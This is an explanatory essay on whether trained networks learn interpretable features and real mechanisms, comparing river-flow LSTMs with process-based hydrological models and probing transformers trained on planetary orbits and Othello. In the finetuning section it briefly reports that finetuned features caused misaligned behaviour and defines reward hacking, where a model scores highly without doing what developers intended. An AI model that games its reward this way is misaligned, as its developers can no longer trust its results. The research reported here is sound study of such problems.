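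They also rotated the activations of one layer at random. The number of concepts fell by 80%, although the layer still contained the same information. The original units were therefore special in a way that class labels alone do not explain, at least in the theory of Reizinger and colleagues. The ReLU probably contributed, because it acts on each unit separately. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also lowered the count considerably, so architecture and training settings can matter as well as labels.

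Not every later test found an advantage for labels. *UniMoCo* (2021) applied the same measure to networks trained with different shares of labelled images. The network trained with 10% of the labels had the largest number of distinct concepts, and the number showed no clear trend as the share of labels increased. Counting concepts from a fixed list also favours networks whose training labels resemble the list, and it misses any feature spread over several units.

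### Asking people where a feature is

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, avoided both limits by testing people on features, which here are directions found with sparse autoencoders. They compared six vision transformers. Two were trained on class labels, two (CLIP and SigLIP) on images with captions, and two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) on images alone. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, and then clicked where they expected the feature in a new image. Chance performance on this task scores 50. Other participants described features in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

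| Network | Training target | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The supervised network ViT-B did better on both measures than the other four networks in its size class. But the two supervised networks differ from each other by 5.7 points, almost as much as ViT-B differs from DINOv3. Networks trained on captions did no better as a group than those trained on images alone. Colin and colleagues therefore point to the broad style of pretraining that the four networks share, rather than the lack of labels as such. A comparison of only six networks, which also differ in their training data, cannot isolate the cause.

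The best predictor of interpretability in the study was how concentrated a feature's activity was. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand, and the rank correlation between concentration and the pointing score was 0.91. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it did so much better than DINOv2. Neither image classification accuracy nor people's confidence predicted interpretability. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores in the table.

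On present evidence, vision networks trained with class labels have somewhat more readable features than those trained without them. Changing the training target may close part of this gap without adding labels.

### Why language models blur the contrast

A language model learns from text without added labels, but people wrote most of that text, and much of it serves as labelled data. "The animal in the photograph is a fox" pairs a description with a category, and "Paris is the capital of France" answers a question somebody might ask. In pretraining, the model learns to predict "fox" and "France" from the words before them, so those words act as labels.

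Each output of a pretrained language model also has a known meaning, the probability of a token in a language people already speak, whereas people have to study an image autoencoder's code to learn what it represents. In this respect the language model resembles a supervised classifier with a very long list of classes, although its hidden units are as unlabelled as those of any other network.

Captions also fall between labelled and unlabelled data. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study by Bau and colleagues, reports that many object detectors appeared in a network trained from scratch to write captions, without being given a list of objects. Asking which distinctions a training target rewards is probably more useful than asking whether the target counts as a label.

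### What later training does to existing features

Finetuning on examples or rewards adds further targets to a network that already has features. The longer study followed single units in AlexNet, a vision network, as it was retrained from recognising objects to recognising scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same concept. When a network trained on scenes was retrained on objects, 135 did. Of the 117 units that changed in the first experiment, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

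Researchers compare a language model's features before and after finetuning, a technique Barez and colleagues call model diffing. The simplest version is to train a sparse autoencoder on the original model and apply it to both models. In one study they describe, researchers directly changed the activity of features that had become more active after finetuning, and found that some of them caused misaligned behaviour. Since the autoencoder was trained on the original model, this suggests that finetuning had strengthened something already present.

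It is harder to show that finetuning has created a new feature, because finetuning can also rotate old ones. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) before finetuning and (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. The old dictionary item now registers it at only 0.8 of its former strength, while a new dictionary may contain an item for the new direction. A researcher could easily report that one feature had weakened and another had appeared. Barez and colleagues say that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, and they advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

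A stricter procedure adapts the dictionary in three stages: first to the original model with the new data, then to the finetuned model with the old data, and finally to the finetuned model with the new data. Features found only at the last stage are the most likely to have come from finetuning.

Rewards leave more open than examples do, because they score a whole answer regardless of how the model arrived at it. This makes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, similar to shortcut learning. How rewards alter internal features is much less clear. Barez and colleagues discuss finetuning as a whole in their account of model diffing, without separating the effects of rewards from those of examples.

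During pretraining, the directions of features keep drifting after their meanings have settled, and an algorithm can persist while the components that implement it change. A model may therefore keep an ability through finetuning even though the circuit researchers found earlier no longer carries it out, so they would have to test the circuit again on the finished model.

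## How process-based models differ from trained networks

Researchers have to work out after training what a network's hidden units represent, because nobody assigns their meanings in advance. In a process-based model, scientists first choose quantities to represent, such as soil water or snow depth, then write an equation for how each one changes and adjust a few parameters to fit observations. River-flow models are useful for comparing the two approaches because hydrologists apply both to the same rivers and can sometimes measure what happens to the water between falling as rain and reaching the river.

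### One reservoir

The simplest river-flow model treats a whole catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, as a single leaky tank:

change in storage = rain − evaporation − outflow

outflow = k × storage

Amounts are in millimetres of water averaged over the catchment, and the model updates them daily. Storage is the water held in the ground, and k is the fraction of it that drains into the river each day. The storage equation must hold because water that enters the catchment either stays there or leaves. The outflow equation rests on an assumption about the land, that it drains at a rate proportional to the water it holds.

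Suppose storage is 100 mm, daily rain is 10 mm, daily evaporation is 2 mm and k is 0.1. Outflow is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 mm, and storage changes by 10 − 2 − 10 = −2 mm, which leaves 98 mm. In a catchment of 100 square kilometres, an outflow of 10 mm a day equals a river flow of about 11.6 cubic metres per second. If the weather stays the same, storage falls towards 80 mm, the level at which outflow equals rain minus evaporation, or 8 mm a day.

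A hydrologist can change one term and calculate the effect. After a week without rain, with evaporation still at 2, the outflow drops from 10 to 3.7 mm a day. If a new forest raises evaporation from 2 to 3, the long-run outflow falls from 8 to 7. If farmers dig drains that double k to 0.2, outflow jumps from 8 to 16 mm a day and then falls back to 8 as the ground dries out.

Each of these answers holds only if the other terms stay the same. A real forest also changes the soil, and so perhaps k, but the model doesn't include that effect unless somebody adds an equation for it.

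### Different models with the same river

Even in the drainage example, someone who knows only the long-run outflow cannot determine k or how much water is in the ground. The outflow is 8 mm a day whatever k is, because it has to equal rain minus evaporation, but storage settles at 80 mm if k is 0.1 and at 40 mm if k is 0.2.

Daily records would settle this particular question. If rain and evaporation both stopped, outflow would fall by 10% a day with the lower k and by 20% a day with the higher one. But a slightly more realistic model brings the problem back. Suppose the catchment has an upper store that drains into a lower store, which drains into the river. One store releases half its water each day and the other a tenth, and both start empty. If 10 mm of rain enters the upper store, the order of the two stores makes no difference to the river:

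| Day after the rain | River flow in both models | Upper and lower storage, fast store on top | Upper and lower storage, slow store on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 7 | 8.1 and 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.25 and 7.55 | 7.29 and 1.51 |

The flows stay equal on every later day and for any pattern of rain, so you could not tell which store is on top even from a century of rain and flow records. But the models disagree as soon as conditions change. If trees then draw 2 mm from the upper store, that store holds plenty of water in the model with the slow store on top, but only 1.25 mm in the other.

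Hydrologists call it equifinality when different parameter values or model structures reproduce the observations equally well. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, traces the term to the study of landforms, where quite different processes and histories can produce similar results. He argues that equifinality is normal in environmental modelling because hydrologists add processes to a model to test ideas about them, and each process adds parameters, usually without the data needed to fix them. Measurement errors add to the problem, and Beven expects that other models would fit imperfect data about as well as even a mathematically perfect one. He proposes keeping all the acceptable models and using them to judge how uncertain a prediction is. *Validation and Equifinality* adds that models which fit past data equally well may give different predictions for changed conditions,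 as with the trees.

Extra measurements help only if they concern the right quantity. Evaporation, for example, includes water that plants release, water that evaporates from the soil and rain that evaporates from leaves. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) points out that a model fitted only to the total can split it among these sources in many ways. Beven also warns that a measurement and a model variable may share a name without being the same quantity. A soil sample gives the moisture at one spot, whereas the model's value may be an average over several metres or more.

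Equifinality resembles the lack of identifiability in networks, but it has different consequences because the variables in a process-based model have physical meanings. Two hidden units can swap places without changing anything that matters, since neither position had a meaning. Stores represent where water is held, so swapping two of them changes the model's description of where the water is, and at most one of the two descriptions is true. Naming the variables therefore makes a process-based model easier to read but also adds ways for it to be wrong.

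### Why large climate models can be opaque too

A climate model is a very large process-based model, and it is hard to understand as a whole even though its parts are readable. Creel describes how scientists build such models by combining separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice, clouds, vegetation and more. Each addition forces adjustments elsewhere. Some are what the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg call kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. The model's output may depend on a kludge that nobody can explain in terms of the physics. As kludges accumulate, the algorithm in the model's description becomes a less reliable guide to what the program computes.

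Climate models also contain many adjustable parameters, because they use simplified formulas to represent clouds and raindrops, which are far too small for a global model to simulate one by one. One parameter, for instance, scales how readily falling raindrops collect cloud water. It has a clear physical meaning, but scientists set its value largely by tuning the model until the results look right.

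In *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, Paul and Proistosescu (2026) tested whether tuning finds the right parameter values. They used a model of a single column of air above the Great Plains, with 31 adjustable parameters for clouds, convection and airborne particles. They ran it with its standard settings and treated the output as observations, then ran it with 500 other parameter sets and picked the one whose clouds matched best. Because the "observations" came from the same model, the true values were known and the equations were exactly right.

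The best match was very close, with a typical error of about 0.01 in the fraction of sky covered by cloud. But most of its parameters were far from their true values. Only two or three were about right, and these were not the same ones in every case. Longer records and more detailed data did not solve the problem. A Bayesian method, which estimates how probable each value is instead of choosing one best set, did better. It recovered most of the parameters that most affected the output, although it assigned high probability to a wrong value for at least one parameter. It could not determine the parameters that had little effect on the output.

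A large climate model is at least partly inference-opaque, because an expert may be unable to say why it predicts a certain amount of warming. It is much less semantically opaque, because the expert can find the formula for raindrops, say what it is supposed to compute and compare it with measurements of rain. No part of an ordinary trained network comes with a description of its function that could be checked this way.

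### A network with a memory

The standard network for predicting river flow is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the weather one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory cells, from each day to the next. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) compares these cells to the state of a traditional model and notes that the cells can retain information for a long time. This matters for snow, which may fall in November but not reach the river until May.

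Each cell has three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) gives the equations. The forget gate f is the share of the old memory that the cell keeps. The input gate i determines how much of a new value, g, the cell adds. The output gate o determines how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. The network computes each gate by applying the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the day's inputs and the previous day's outputs. It computes g similarly, using the hyperbolic tangent instead of the sigmoid.

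Moving yesterday's storage to the right-hand side of the reservoir equation makes it easy to compare with the equations for one cell:

| | Reservoir | LSTM memory cell |
|---|---|---|
| Update | S<sub>today</sub> = (1 − k) × S<sub>yesterday</sub> + rain − evaporation | c<sub>today</sub> = f × c<sub>yesterday</sub> + i × g |
| Output | k × S<sub>yesterday</sub> | o × tanh(c<sub>today</sub>) |
| Share of memory kept | 1 − k, the same every day | f, recomputed every day |
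| Meaning of the memory | Water in the ground, in millimetres | None assigned |

A cell can reproduce the reservoir's behaviour. If the cell stores water in units of 100 mm, it starts at 1. With f = 0.9 and i × g = 0.08, it moves to 0.9 × 1 + 0.08 = 0.98, which matches the reservoir's fall from 100 to 98 mm. The cell can also keep nearly all of its stored value in freezing weather and release it in a thaw. The reservoir cannot do this, because with k = 0.1 it would lose about 96% of a snowfall within a month.

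The equations also treat outflow differently. In the reservoir, k appears in both the update and the output, so the 10 mm that drain from the ground are the same 10 mm that reach the river. An ordinary LSTM has separate weights for forgetting and for output, so the amount its memory loses need not equal the river flow it predicts. Its equations don't require it to conserve water, and if it does, it is because training on river flow happened to favour it.

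Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, write process-based models and LSTMs in the same general form. The new state is a function of the day's inputs, the old state and parameters, and the flow is a function of the state. Hydrologists choose those functions in a process-based model, but in an LSTM they choose only the gates and the number of cells, and training sets the weights that determine what the gates do.

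### Three differences and how sharp they are

*Deep learning, explained* (Razavi, 2021) attributes deep learning to connectionism, hyper-flexibility and vigorous optimisation, and calls all three alien to process-based modelling. *Coevolution of machine learning and process-based modelling* (Razavi, Hannah and colleagues, 2022) defines these terms. Connectionism means combining many identical or similar operations whose separate roles are hard to tell apart, whereas each part of a process-based model represents a particular component of the system. A hyper-flexible model has enough adjustable parameters to fit practically any dataset. Vigorous optimisation means changing those parameters in whatever way improves the fit. A hydrologist would worry if two very different values of k fitted equally well, but someone who wants only good forecasts from a network has little reason to care which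 of many possible sets of weights produced them.

The most convincing of these contrasts is in the roles of the parts. It holds even for a model with two stores that uses the same equation for both, because someone has said which store represents the soil. Flexibility is more a matter of degree. An LSTM with 64 cells and 24 inputs has about 23,000 weights and the reservoir has one parameter, but many useful models lie in between. Process-based models can also be heavily optimised in practice, as the tuning of climate models shows.

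Razavi and colleagues connect these differences to three uses of a model. They expect machine learning to predict well while the system stays the same. They consider it less reliable for "what if" questions that go far beyond the training data or involve a change in the system itself, where built-in knowledge may keep a process-based model reliable. They also expect most networks to help little in finding out why a system behaves as it does, because parts of the network are hard to match to parts of the system. However, a process-based model can be limited by the old ideas built into it, while a network may predict well even when nobody has understood or measured every process involved.

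For several years, hydrologists seemed forced to choose between readable equations and accurate forecasts. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* (2025) describes LSTMs as the dominant approach across large regions and consistently more accurate than traditional models. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) still calls them the state of the art.

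*From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, November 2026) largely closed the gap between process-based models and trained networks for rivers with flow records. Xia's model has 14 state variables and 35 parameters per catchment. It conserves water, and every change to it had to follow from a stated assumption about a process, such as how plants respond to spring warmth. AI agents helped build and test these changes. A neural network sets the parameters from facts about each catchment, such as its climate and soils, but is not used in the daily calculation.

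The usual score for such models is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. These are the median scores for 2011–2019, years that played no part in fitting the models:

| Catchments | Xia's model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, used in training | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| United States, used in training | 0.765 | 0.751 |
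| Australia, used in training | 0.778 | 0.762 |
| United States, not used in training | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Australia, not used in training | 0.614 | 0.692 |

The LSTM did better on the unfamiliar Australian catchments. On the American ones its median was also higher, but the typical difference within a catchment was close to zero. In the catchments used for training, averages of three LSTMs did slightly better than averages of three versions of Xia's model. Still, the results count against the idea that accurate river forecasts require a model whose parts have no stated meaning.

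Xia's data are also relevant to the claim that built-in knowledge helps in unfamiliar conditions. In the driest Australian years, the other process-based models, including one that got its parameters from a network, predicted one and a half to two and a half times the observed flow in a typical catchment. Xia's model predicted 17% too much and the LSTM 7% too much. These results do not refute Razavi and colleagues, because a dry year is a much milder test than a new dam or a lasting change of climate. But a model with physical equations can evidently still predict poorly in a drought if the equations leave out something that matters there.

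A high score does not show that the fourteen state variables are right either. Xia says that further evidence is needed to show that the individual processes are physically real, including measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation. The two interchangeable stores are a simple example of why flow records are not enough.

### Looking for soil moisture in an LSTM

If an LSTM predicts river flow well, its memory may contain something like the water stores that hydrologists write into their models. *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (Lees, Reece and colleagues, 2022) looked for such stores in a single LSTM trained to predict daily river flow in 669 British catchments. For each prediction, the LSTM received a year of daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation (the amount that would evaporate if water were plentiful), and 21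 fixed facts about the catchment, such as its soils and slopes. It received no measurements of soil moisture or snow, as inputs or as targets.

Lees and colleagues then froze the network and trained linear probes on its 64 memory cells. A probe is a simple model that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Here, each probe computed a weighted sum of the memory values plus a constant. They trained one probe for each of four soil layers to match the soil moisture in ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of conditions at the land surface. Each probe used the same weights in every catchment.

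The median correlations between the probes' estimates and the targets were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77, from the top layer to the deepest. Lees and colleagues suggest that the estimates were better for the shallower layers because those layers have more to do with river flow. A snow probe trained on all 669 catchments found nothing, because so few of them get much snow. A probe trained on only the 33 snowy catchments had a median correlation of 0.84.

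The study's abstract reports an R² above 0.8 for the fits, but the figures in the body are correlations. In a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the correlation and gives the share of the variation that the fit accounts for. A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to about 81% of the variation, 0.84 to 71%, and 0.77 to 59%. These are good fits, though less close than the abstract suggests.

The probes tracked changes in soil moisture much better than they estimated its average level. In an unusually dry catchment, the estimates rose and fell at the right times but stayed near the British average. Giving the probe a separate constant for each catchment largely fixed this, and so did replacing it with a small neural network.

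### Two control tests

A probe can find a pattern that has little to do with the quantity of interest. For example, almost anything with a yearly cycle will correlate somewhat with soil moisture. Lees and colleagues therefore retrained the probes on mismatched data. In one test, the probes estimated soil moisture in one catchment from the LSTM's memory of another. In the other, the researchers shifted the data by 180 days, so that the memory of a winter day might be paired with the soil moisture of a summer day. The correlations for the original probes are slightly higher in the report on these controls than in the main results.

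| Soil layer | Original | Memory of another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The correlations fell in both tests, so the memory contains information about the particular place and time. But they fell only modestly when the memory came from another catchment. In the layer from 7 to 28 cm, the wrong catchment's memory still accounted for about 58% of the variation, compared with 81% for the right one. British catchments share much of their weather, as Lees and colleagues note, so a large part of the fit evidently reflects conditions across the country.

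These controls also do not show how much of the result is due to training. Storage in the reservoir model is a running total of past rain minus evaporation, in which each day's contribution shrinks by 10% a day. A linear probe might be able to reconstruct a similar total from an untrained network whose cells happened to retain past weather at various rates. Probing such a network, or running averages of the weather, would show how much training added.

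### What the probes establish

The study supports the claim that soil moisture and snow can be read fairly accurately, with simple arithmetic, from the memory of a network trained only to predict flow. Lees and colleagues go further and conclude that the LSTM gets the right results for physically plausible reasons, but the evidence for that is weaker.

ERA5-Land, which supplied targets for the probes, calculates soil moisture with a process-based model driven by reconstructed weather, without using direct soil moisture observations. The probes therefore show that the LSTM's memory resembles the internal state of another model. Lees and colleagues also used satellite-derived estimates, smoothed over seven days, as targets, and the median correlation was 0.64. The satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other. Because the targets disagree so much, it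 is hard to say how closely the memory follows the actual water in the soil.

A more basic limit is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. Suppose someone adds a running average of temperature to the reservoir model but leaves the outflow equation unchanged. A probe could read that average perfectly, yet deleting it would not change the modelled outflow. Lees and colleagues point out that training shaped the network's memory to reduce errors in flow, which makes it likely that much of the memory is useful. That does not mean the network uses every quantity a probe can extract.

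An intervention would be a better test. In the reservoir, removing 20 mm from storage lowers the next day's outflow by 2 mm and total outflow over the following months by 20 mm. Researchers could similarly change an LSTM's memory in March so that a probe's snow estimate falls, and check whether the predicted spring flow falls by a sensible amount. Lees and colleagues report no such experiment.

The earlier study by Kratzert and colleagues provides part of the missing evidence. They trained a separate LSTM, with only ten memory cells, for each of two American river basins, one with snow and one without. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each input contributes to a chosen number in the network. This method adds up the slopes of that number with respect to each input as the inputs change from zero to their actual values. In the snowy basin, the predicted flow during the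 spring melt depended on the weather of the previous 140 to 150 days, roughly back to the start of winter, but in late summer it depended on less than 20 days of weather.

One cell in the snowy basin's network behaved much like a snow store. Precipitation raised its value and sunshine lowered it, but only when the temperature was near or below freezing. Together, these results show that the weather affects the cell as it would affect snow, and that winter weather affects the spring forecast, but not that the effect on the forecast passes through this cell. However, several cells correlated with more than one of the stores in a traditional model of the same basins. The correlations with groundwater were stronger in the basin where groundwater contributed a smaller share of the flow, and Kratzert and colleagues could not explain why.

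Probes also detect only what researchers think to look for, since training one requires a target. Lees and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that most traditional models already include soil moisture and snow, so the mere presence of these stores is unlikely to explain why the LSTM predicted flow better than those models. The advantage might come from how the stores interact, or from something nobody probed for, such as the effect of dams and water withdrawals. *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall-Runoff Simulations* (2025) adds that researchers are not guaranteed to find physically meaningful hidden units in every network.

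## Whether accurate prediction shows that a network has learned the process

Lees and colleagues could read something like soil moisture from a network that predicts river flow well. The network may have learned how a catchment works, but accurate prediction may not be enough to show this. Rivers are a poor test of whether a network that predicts a system accurately has learned the mechanism behind it, because nobody knows the whole mechanism of a catchment. Planetary orbits are a better test, because researchers can simulate them from a law they know exactly.

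### Two ways to predict an orbit

Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Someone who has recorded a planet's positions for long enough can fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position by continuing along the curve. Newton's method starts from the force between the sun and the planet:

F = G × m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> / r²

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force determines the planet's acceleration, which changes its velocity, which changes its position. This method needs the planet's current position and velocity and the sun's mass, but no earlier history.

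For a single planet, an ellipse and Newton's method predict the same positions, so a list of accurate positions cannot show which method produced it. Their predictions differ when something else changes the motion. If a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer predicts its path, but Newton's method still works once the engine's force is added.

### A transformer trained on orbits

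In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. They turned the coordinates into tokens by dividing each axis into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own symbol. The training data came to 20 billion tokens.

On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets usually move only a little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position would already account for about 99.8% of the variation around its average position. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller for predictions 100 steps ahead.

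### The inductive bias probe

A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on the same masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues call these facts, which determine what happens next, the state of the system. To check whether the transformer had learned the mechanics, they tested its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some kinds of function rather than others.

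One of their smaller experiments illustrates the test. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. The state is the walker's position. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3.

The probe gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and finetunes the network on a small set of sequences with these labels. It then records the network's answers for other sequences and repeats the procedure with new random labels. A network respects the state if sequences that end at the same position get the same answer. It distinguishes states if sequences that end at different positions do not consistently get the same answer.

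| What the network's answers depend on | "Right" and "right, right, left" get the same answer | "Right" and "right, right" get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The walker's position | always | half the time |
| Nothing (it always answers 1) | always | never |
| The last move | about half the time | never |
| The exact sequence | about half the time | about half the time |

The correct result in the last column is one half, because two random labels are equal half the time. Only the network that follows the walker's position does well in both columns. Vafa and colleagues rescale the two measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on the walker's moves always gave a legal move as its top prediction, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM did better, with 0.78 and 0.92.

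For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues finetuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state. The finetuned transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

### Five false laws of gravity

They also finetuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force on a planet. To find out what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. Three did not contain the distance, including cos(cos(2.19 × m<sub>1</sub>)), which depends only on one of the masses.

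A comparison model received the true masses and positions and made its predictions by looking up the two most similar cases in the training data. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the search can evidently find the law when the predictions follow it.

Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That slightly overstates the result, because all five samples came from one finetuned network, which computes one function. If no short formula fits the network's predictions, the search will probably return a different poor approximation for each sample. The result does show that the transformer did not use Newton's law to predict forces.

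The force on a planet also depends on its mass, which cannot be worked out from its positions in the main simulations. The planets there do not affect the sun or one another, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow exactly the same orbit, even though the force on the heavy one is greater. The comparison model did not have this problem, because it was given the masses.

This cannot explain the whole failure. The finetuning data included two true force values from each test system, which would have been enough to set the scale. In another test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal both masses. This time they recovered the formula m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>, which is also wrong.

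### Enough of the board to make a legal move

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. A transcript lists only the squares where they played, so a reader has to work out the colour of each disc. A transformer trained on 20 million transcripts gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. On the inductive bias probe, it scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards.

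Different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so a network can predict legal moves without keeping track of every disc. Vafa and colleagues finetuned networks to reconstruct the board from a transcript and found that the incorrect boards often still allowed exactly the right moves. On the probe, the transformer was also worse at distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. All five types of network tested showed this gap.

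These networks learned roughly what their training rewarded. Earlier researchers used linear probes to read the Othello board from a network's activations, but a network need not use everything a probe can read.

### What finetuning can reveal

Finetuning changes a network's weights, so it is hard to tell from the results what the network had learned beforehand. The network may succeed at the new task because it learned what it needed from the new examples, or fail because there were too few examples to bring out something it had already learned.

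Comparing it with an untrained network of the same design deals with the first possibility. For the Othello transformer, this comparison produced a puzzling result:

| | Untrained | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the board | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishing boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy at saying which player has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |

Training on transcripts weakened the transformer's bias towards the true board, as measured by the probe, but greatly improved its ability to learn a task that depends on the board. The weights must have contained something useful that the probe did not measure.

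The scores also depend on how much finetuning data the experimenters use, so they reflect both the network and the way it was finetuned. With 10 examples, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the board and 0.36 for distinguishing boards. With 500 examples, the first score fell to 0.58 and the second rose to 0.85.

A smaller experiment suggests that a model can fail to apply a law it is able to state. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times, along with the strength of the force at ten of those times. They asked for the missing values without mentioning that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, though all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. So the orbit transformer's failure is good evidence that it does not readily apply Newton's mechanics to new tasks, but weaker evidence that its weights contain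 nothing like those mechanics.

### Continuous positions and a shorter context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on the tokens. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. They used linear probes to look for a map of the bins in the original transformer and got an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from the probes' estimates broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Newton's force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map. But the transformer could hardly have predicted positions so accurately without some way of distinguishing nearby bins, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store the map in a form that linear probes miss.

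They then ran smaller experiments on simpler data, with one planet per system and a sun that always had the same mass. The network received the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. At first its errors built up quickly during long forecasts, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this.

Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use (its context) and trained linear probes for the shape of the ellipse and for the force.

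| | Context of 100 positions | Context of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Error in long forecasts | lower | higher |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the long context Keplerian and the one with the short context Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better forecasts, probably because it could average out errors. A network given only two positions has to estimate the planet's velocity from the difference between them. If each position has a random error of about 0.01, continuing the planet's motion in a straight line gives an error of about 0.022. This error matters a great deal in a long forecast, because the network's slightly wrong predictions become its next inputs.

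The network with more accurate predictions had a less accurate representation of the force, so accurate prediction does not show that a network has learned the mechanism. The Keplerian network had still learned something true, because the planets in these data do move in ellipses.

### How much the two-point network discovered

A standard approximation in physics gives a planet's next position from its last two:

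next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun, which is at (0, 0), at a distance of 1, in units where gravity's acceleration at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet's previous position was (0.980, −0.199) and its current position is (1, 0). Without gravity, it would move in a straight line to 2 × (1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) = (1.020, 0.199). With gravity, it moves to (0.980, 0.199), so its first coordinate is 0.040 closer to the sun's. Dividing 0.040 by the squared time step, 0.04, gives 1, the acceleration due to gravity.

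Any network that predicts the next position accurately from these two points has to supply that 0.040, so it must compute something close to the acceleration. The probe's success is therefore less surprising than it looks. Rearranging the formula gives

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / (time step)²

This is a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe can compute it. If the activations contain the three positions, the probe can find the approximate acceleration regardless of how the network made its prediction.

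The approximation fails when a planet passes close to the sun and travels far in one step, so an R² of 0.999 suggests that the activations contain something closer to the true force. But the sun's mass never changes in these data, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. A probe that combines hundreds of activations might predict much of the force even in an untrained network, and Liu and colleagues do not report testing one. They also do not report changing the force signal inside the network to see whether the predicted position changes accordingly.

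The researchers chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's equation links acceleration to position. Scientists studying an unknown system have no such equation to guide them, and choosing by forecast accuracy would have led to the longer context. But the researchers had not built gravity into the network. It still had to learn how acceleration depends on position, and if it had been trained on weights attached to springs, it would have had to learn a force that grows with distance.

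Two positions are enough only because every sun has the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, some suns were ten times as heavy as others. When masses vary, two positions still give the planet's velocity, but working out the strength of the sun's pull takes at least a third. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but this remains speculation.

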